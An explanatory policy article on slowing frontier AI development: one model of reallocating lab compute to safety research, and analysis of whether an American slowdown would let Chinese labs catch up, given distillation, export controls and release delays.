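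Safety work does more good when it is done early, because its results reduce every later danger. Customers also lose less, since the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them at the start. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a more extreme plan, in which a lab first puts all its compute into safety and then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. By then it has more compute, so it can keep to the same schedule while using a smaller share of its compute for capability research.

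If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan in the table reduces it to 14%. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a single number, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The plan cuts *H* by almost half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the chance at full speed is 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%.

### What Gan assumed

Gan does not present the falls from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% as forecasts. The 18-month schedule and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25% is a lower starting figure that he chose himself. He assumed the starting shares of compute, and that AI research becomes ten times as fast over the period for the same amount of compute. He also assumed that half of what the lab learns about safety needs no special compute, that the rest has diminishing returns, and that the danger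 ends when development ends.

Gan also assumed a value for the productivity of safety research, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgement of the risk under a system of safety cases, which Gan treated as the risk after a pause. Some inputs are loosely connected to real financial accounts. For example, he assumed that compute doubles every six months, and Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

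The results depend heavily on some of these assumptions. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would be 97.9% at full speed and 96.8% with a constant 14.5% of compute for safety. If the danger continued at the same level after development ended, the chance would exceed 99% even under the safer plan. Gan also assumes that the lab obeys and that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute, which Larsen and Dean's audits are meant to ensure.

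Who should give up compute also depends on the lab's starting allocation and the regulator's limits. With the same limits, capability research should contribute if it starts with more than 64% of the lab's compute, no matter how much customers could use later. It should also contribute if the regulator lets customers lose a third of their services, because each further cut hurts them more.

Larsen and Dean's imaginary lab is right at the line of 64% of compute for capability research, and real labs may be above or below it. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra safety research should displace capability research. But the 73% also includes free users, safety work and the company's everyday use of its own models, so capability research's share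 could be below 64%. A verified disclosure of the kind Larsen and Dean want would show whether it is.

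## Late 2026: Would a slower American frontier let China overtake?

Gan limited the delay in his model because a rival might overtake the lab. For American labs as a group, the rivals that worry people most are in China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and that if they slow down more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

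Comparing the length of a slowdown with the size of the lead makes sense only if Chinese labs would keep their pace. They might not, because they learn a lot from American models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tried to estimate how an American slowdown would affect them.

### How far behind Chinese labs would be on their own

The estimate starts from the present gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. ChinaTalk puts the gap at six to seven months but thinks the true lead is about two months longer, because Epoch AI dates models by public release and American labs often delay releasing their best models.

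The think tank IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. If only compute mattered, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead.

IFP then estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of the 13 months by copying the outputs of American models, as much as they would gain from having four times as many chips. ChinaTalk concludes that without this copying they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

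In this kind of copying, called distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had found three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges. Anthropic later reported that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The follower copies what the stronger model learned through the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which the American lab paid for.

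Followers also save money by waiting. American labs pay high prices for new data and training tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and for far less a few months later. Followers can also adopt methods the leader has already shown to work.

Other ideas spread through papers, blog posts, gossip and people who change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Spies can also steal research secrets or a model's weights. IFP's 6.5 months covers only distillation, so ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain somewhat more in total.

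The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin. IFP relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used its R1 model to train smaller ones. Epoch AI looked at similar experiments and found that the savings varied enormously between them. It guessed that distillation could make a lab's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. IFP's fourfold figure fits that guess. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but his centre grew out of IFP, so his view is not really independent.

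Chinese labs may also have closed part of the gap with their own inventions. Moonshot, for example, says its Kimi K3 model improved through changes to its architecture, not distillation. If such inventions explain much of the catching up, a slowdown by American labs would slow China less than ChinaTalk expects. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and American labs can copy Chinese inventions too.

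### Why other estimates of the gap differ

Some published estimates of the gap are shorter. In September Mozilla, which makes Firefox, estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK AI Security Institute, much of whose testing concerns cyberattacks, had put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind. Its estimate for most of 2025 had been six to ten months.

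These figures don't measure the same thing. Comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing China with America, even though most leading open models are Chinese. Epoch AI's seven months is an average over several years and many kinds of test, while Mozilla's figure is based on the length of task that models can complete. The gap on cyber tasks could easily be shorter than the general one, because breaking into software is largely coding, and according to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs have copied most and come closest in coding. A lab can also tune a model to do well on popular tests.

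The best figure to use depends on the worry. For someone who fears cyberattacks with a downloadable model, it is a measure of open models' cyber skills, but those skills are a poor guide to who will automate AI research first. A better guide would be a comparison of the models each country's labs use internally, which outsiders can't test.

The trend is also unclear. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated that the length of tasks these models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. But by late November, Tom's Hardware predicted in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap would widen to as much as nine months because of new American restrictions on chips and distillation.

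### If American labs slow their research

In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, labs face limits on their compute or on their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

If American labs cut the compute they use to build more capable models by three quarters and Chinese labs cut nothing, the American advantage in compute would fall from sixteenfold to fourfold. By IFP's conversion, losing those two doublings would set American progress back 6.5 months. The remaining lead would depend on how much Chinese labs could still gain by copying American labs once the gap had narrowed.

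| Delay to American progress | American lead if copying always closes half the gap | American lead if copying is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| **6.5 months** | 3.25 months | None |
| **12 months** | 0.5 months | China leads by 5.5 months |

Closing half the gap is the more plausible assumption, because a follower has less to learn from a leader as the gap narrows, and little once it has caught up. Each month of American delay then shortens the lead by half a month, so Chinese labs draw level after 13 months of delay rather than 6.5. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much China relies on American models.

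But a fourfold cut might cause a longer delay than IFP's conversion implies, especially if having fewer chips for experiments also slowed the discovery of better methods. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that a 15% cap on capability research, a cut of slightly more than fourfold in their example, would cause a delay of about a year. The American lead would then shrink to about two weeks, well within the error of every number used here. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore much safer for a modest cut than for one as large as Larsen and Dean want.

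Limiting the use of AI in research carries another risk, because American labs would give up some of the advantage they get from having more chips. Epoch AI points out that labs with more chips can run more AI models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. Chinese labs, meanwhile, could keep automating research with the models they had.

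### If American labs hold back finished models

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, labs keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it, because Chinese labs would have less to copy.

Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January. If it releases the model at once, Chinese labs match it seven months later, in August. Without copying, they would need 13 months and match it the following February. If the lab instead holds the model back until July, Chinese labs lose six months of copying and match it in February. The American lead grows from seven months to 13 when measured from the model's completion, but stays at seven when measured from its release.

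Holding the model for more than six months would not slow Chinese labs further, because they would reach the same level on their own in February. If the American lab waited past February, Chinese labs could release first.

This example holds only if copying doesn't start until a model is released. If half of what Chinese labs gain comes from stolen secrets, shared suppliers and gossip, they match the model in November. The true lead is then ten months, but the public lead is only four.

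ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, since capabilities inside the lab grow as fast as before. Delays also keep a strong model inside the lab for longer, giving spies more time to steal it. The labs would lose revenue while they waited, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of the lost sales would go to Chinese companies.

### What export controls and better security would change

The United States has recently tightened restrictions on chips and on copying AI models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures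 against distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner, because distillation helps with post-training, the later stage that refines a model between major releases. Limits on rented chips would affect the pretraining of the next flagship models more.

There are early signs of both effects. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cited unnamed people saying that Z.ai's next flagship model was late, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

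IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If Chinese labs lost both without replacing them, America's compute advantage would grow from 16 to about 29 times. By IFP's conversion, that would add nearly three months to the 13-month American lead. The real effect would probably be smaller, since large Chinese companies have stockpiled chips and middlemen may find data centres in other countries.

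Stopping distillation could add more than twice as much to the present gap, but it would do less to make a long slowdown safe. A lab that relies on copying can close a gap but struggles to overtake. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly gave this as a reason for banning his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If American labs stood still for long enough, the outcome would depend on how fast Chinese labs could progress by themselves, which depends heavily on chips. Copying still matters, because a lab that has caught up needs a smaller breakthrough of its own to get ahead.

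Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. A lab can hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model to write software still have to see the code and many of the model's actions, and they can train another model on what they see.

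Preventing distillation would also remove much of the advantage of delaying releases, because Chinese labs would no longer learn much from a released model. Doing both would therefore extend the lead by less than the two effects combined. Protecting weights and research secrets helps in either case, and a lab that keeps its best model private needs that protection more.

### Acting alone or seeking an agreement

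ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need a deal with China to regulate its own labs. Lifland and colleagues argued similarly in August that domestic pacing would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would change the race too little to matter, since a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. That argument is persuasive for rules that require a few weeks of testing, but not for a cap that gives up most of the compute advantage.

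Lifland nevertheless thinks a domestic slowdown is unlikely to be enough, because he expects safety to take many years, far longer than the American lead. If safety needed five extra years, using up the whole 13-month lead would provide about a fifth of that time. A long slowdown would also give China time to build its own chip industry. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that China could match or nearly match the United States in making AI chips within a decade if it keeps importing advanced chipmaking machines at the recent rate. He thinks cutting off those imports could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s.

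Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Meanwhile, the United States would try to slow China down. This plan needs a lead too, because the pause might use up much of the 13 months before anyone knew whether the talks had failed.

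Amodei also wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he seems to expect more from a slowdown at home. He and Lifland could accept all of ChinaTalk's estimates and still disagree, because their dispute is mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe.

Sacks's conclusion is the opposite of Lifland's. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, he argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. People who share his view can point out that the estimates are rough, that the gap has at times been only four months, and that a short lead could become decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly. These are good reasons to be careful about a year-long cap, but weaker reasons to reject a delay that lasts a few weeks or applies only to releases. 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile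 with a belief that every month of the lead matters.

Qian complains that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, none had a clear answer. She thinks the reluctance to slow down comes partly from exaggerated fears about China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

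A lab or government that cites China as its reason not to slow down could answer Qian by saying how large a lead it needs, how it would measure that lead, and how much of the lead it would then be willing to give up for safety. If American labs needed to stay three months ahead and copying always closed half the gap, they could accept a delay of about seven months.
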